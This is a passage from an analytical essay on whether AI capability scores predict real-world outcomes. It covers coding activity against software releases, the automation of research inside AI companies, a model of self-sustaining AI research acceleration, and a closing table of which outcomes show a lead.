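Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app stores had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not.

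They explain the shrinking effect by the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all, as in Dafoe's function min(X, Y, Z). For a single stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

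where A is the code coming from AI and H is the human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and no further increase in A can raise it by more than that. A tracker who expected ten times the code to produce anything like ten times the software would be very wrong.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) accompanies a study of 160,000 developers. The study estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this increases output by only 3.6%.

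Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches, which is stronger evidence for a link with capability than He and colleagues could obtain at a single company. The timing also suggests that new models affect coding quickly, so a benchmark score published at launch would give little advance warning. Scores could give more warning of changes in software releases and app use, but the effect on releases is much smaller, and no effect on total app use has appeared.

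### AI research as an outcome of its own

Effects on AI research need a separate test because the people who build a model can use it before anyone else and know how to fit it into their work. Better models may also speed up the research that produces the next models, so the scores and the outcome can affect each other.

The companies publish several measures of this, most of which describe how much they use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how far it has automated its own research and development. Using its own models, it rated Claude as leading 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day. This doesn't show an eightfold rise in research, because in the GitHub data a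 17-fold rise in lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks, such as 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, are closer to measuring an outcome. According to OpenAI's September data, people had to step in during more than half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company's spending on AI for its researchers has grown much faster than one might expect from these results. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

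Much of that rise began in late July. Willison guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The public saw Astra's benchmark scores only in September. If he is right, those scores came out more than a month after OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked, so a public benchmark can be a lagging indicator of this outcome.

AI agents made only small contributions in an independent test by METR, The Decoder reports. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours.

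Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a harvest robot that quickly picks the apples it can reach and leaves the rest to people. A more capable model is like a taller robot, which can reach apples the last one couldn't. A burst of improvements after a new model arrives may therefore be a poor guide to how fast later ones will come.

### How strong is the feedback?

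Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is a stricter condition than the twofold speedup in Anthropic's policy, since progress can double in speed once and then stay at the new rate. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

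They estimate the first factor from past growth. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. The third factor is about 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch AI's index. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

For the actual figure, they start in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the leading Claude model of that month. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

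4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even 2 times gives only 4% per point.

The average may hide a recent increase, though, because the early points probably added less than the later ones. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect appears to be getting stronger. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They say the most uncertain part is the effect of capability on research. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

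The paper also explains why AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy does not. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and programs can often check this work. The furniture maker needs broader abilities, such as judging whether a supplier's bill looks right. If the narrow abilities improve first, coding and mathematics scores could be good leading indicators for AI research but poor ones for bookkeeping.

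### What sets the pace of wider effects

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new AI capabilities take a long time to have real-world impact, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and customers have to learn to use them and change how they work. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the whole building around the new technology. Unreliability slows adoption further, because a system that usually works is not good enough for many jobs.

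The developer studies support much of this. Even under favorable conditions, the company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its number of pull requests, and the load on each reviewer doubled as the work increased. Outside software, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

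The opposing case is that more capable AI removes the causes of delay. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's accounts and check work that people used to check, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their study, Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. Chatbots also need no new machinery. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

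That 53% is good evidence that people can get access to AI quickly, but it includes people who use it only occasionally. The change in code review is more relevant. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI took over some of the reviewing, which had been holding up other work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that is a rough measure of quality and would miss code that is hard to maintain.

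Demirer and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that the bottlenecks are easing. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. All three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%, one-sixth as much. Newer tools increased releases, but a smaller share of the extra coding reached that stage. Agents that work alone are recent, and firms may not have adjusted to them yet.

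Both sides can accept that capability comes before real-world effects, but they disagree about how long the delay is and whether it is shrinking. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people tracking the indicators will get plenty of warning but will find it hard to predict the year the effects arrive. If more capable AI shortens the delay, warning time will shrink with each new generation of models. Researchers could test this by choosing a fixed effect, such as a 20% rise in releases, and recording how long it takes to appear after each generation of tools.

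### The outcomes with evidence of a lead

None of these studies compares a forecast that uses capability scores with one that ignores them, so none completes the test described at the start. The amount of support they provide varies by outcome.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Has a lead been shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by people who adopt AI | Gains grew with each kind of tool and followed major launches | A link, with little delay |
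| Software releases | Up 30%, far less than coding activity | In part, for a small effect |
| Use of new apps | No increase | No |
| AI companies' revenue | About threefold growth a year | No, because the trend is too steady to test |
| Firms' use of AI | Slower growth than the time horizon | No, for the same reason |
| Productivity across the economy | Nine in ten executives report no effect | No, because there is little effect to predict so far |
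| AI research | Rapid growth in use inside companies | In part, but public scores may come too late |

The time horizon is the only indicator in these comparisons with several years of data, and it mostly measures software work. Separate scores for transfer and planning can hardly be tested yet. ARC-AGI-3 was nearly saturated within six months of its launch, so forecasters had almost no time to use changes in its scores to predict anything else. An analyst who wants to test the next benchmark should record a forecast when it launches, while scores are still low.
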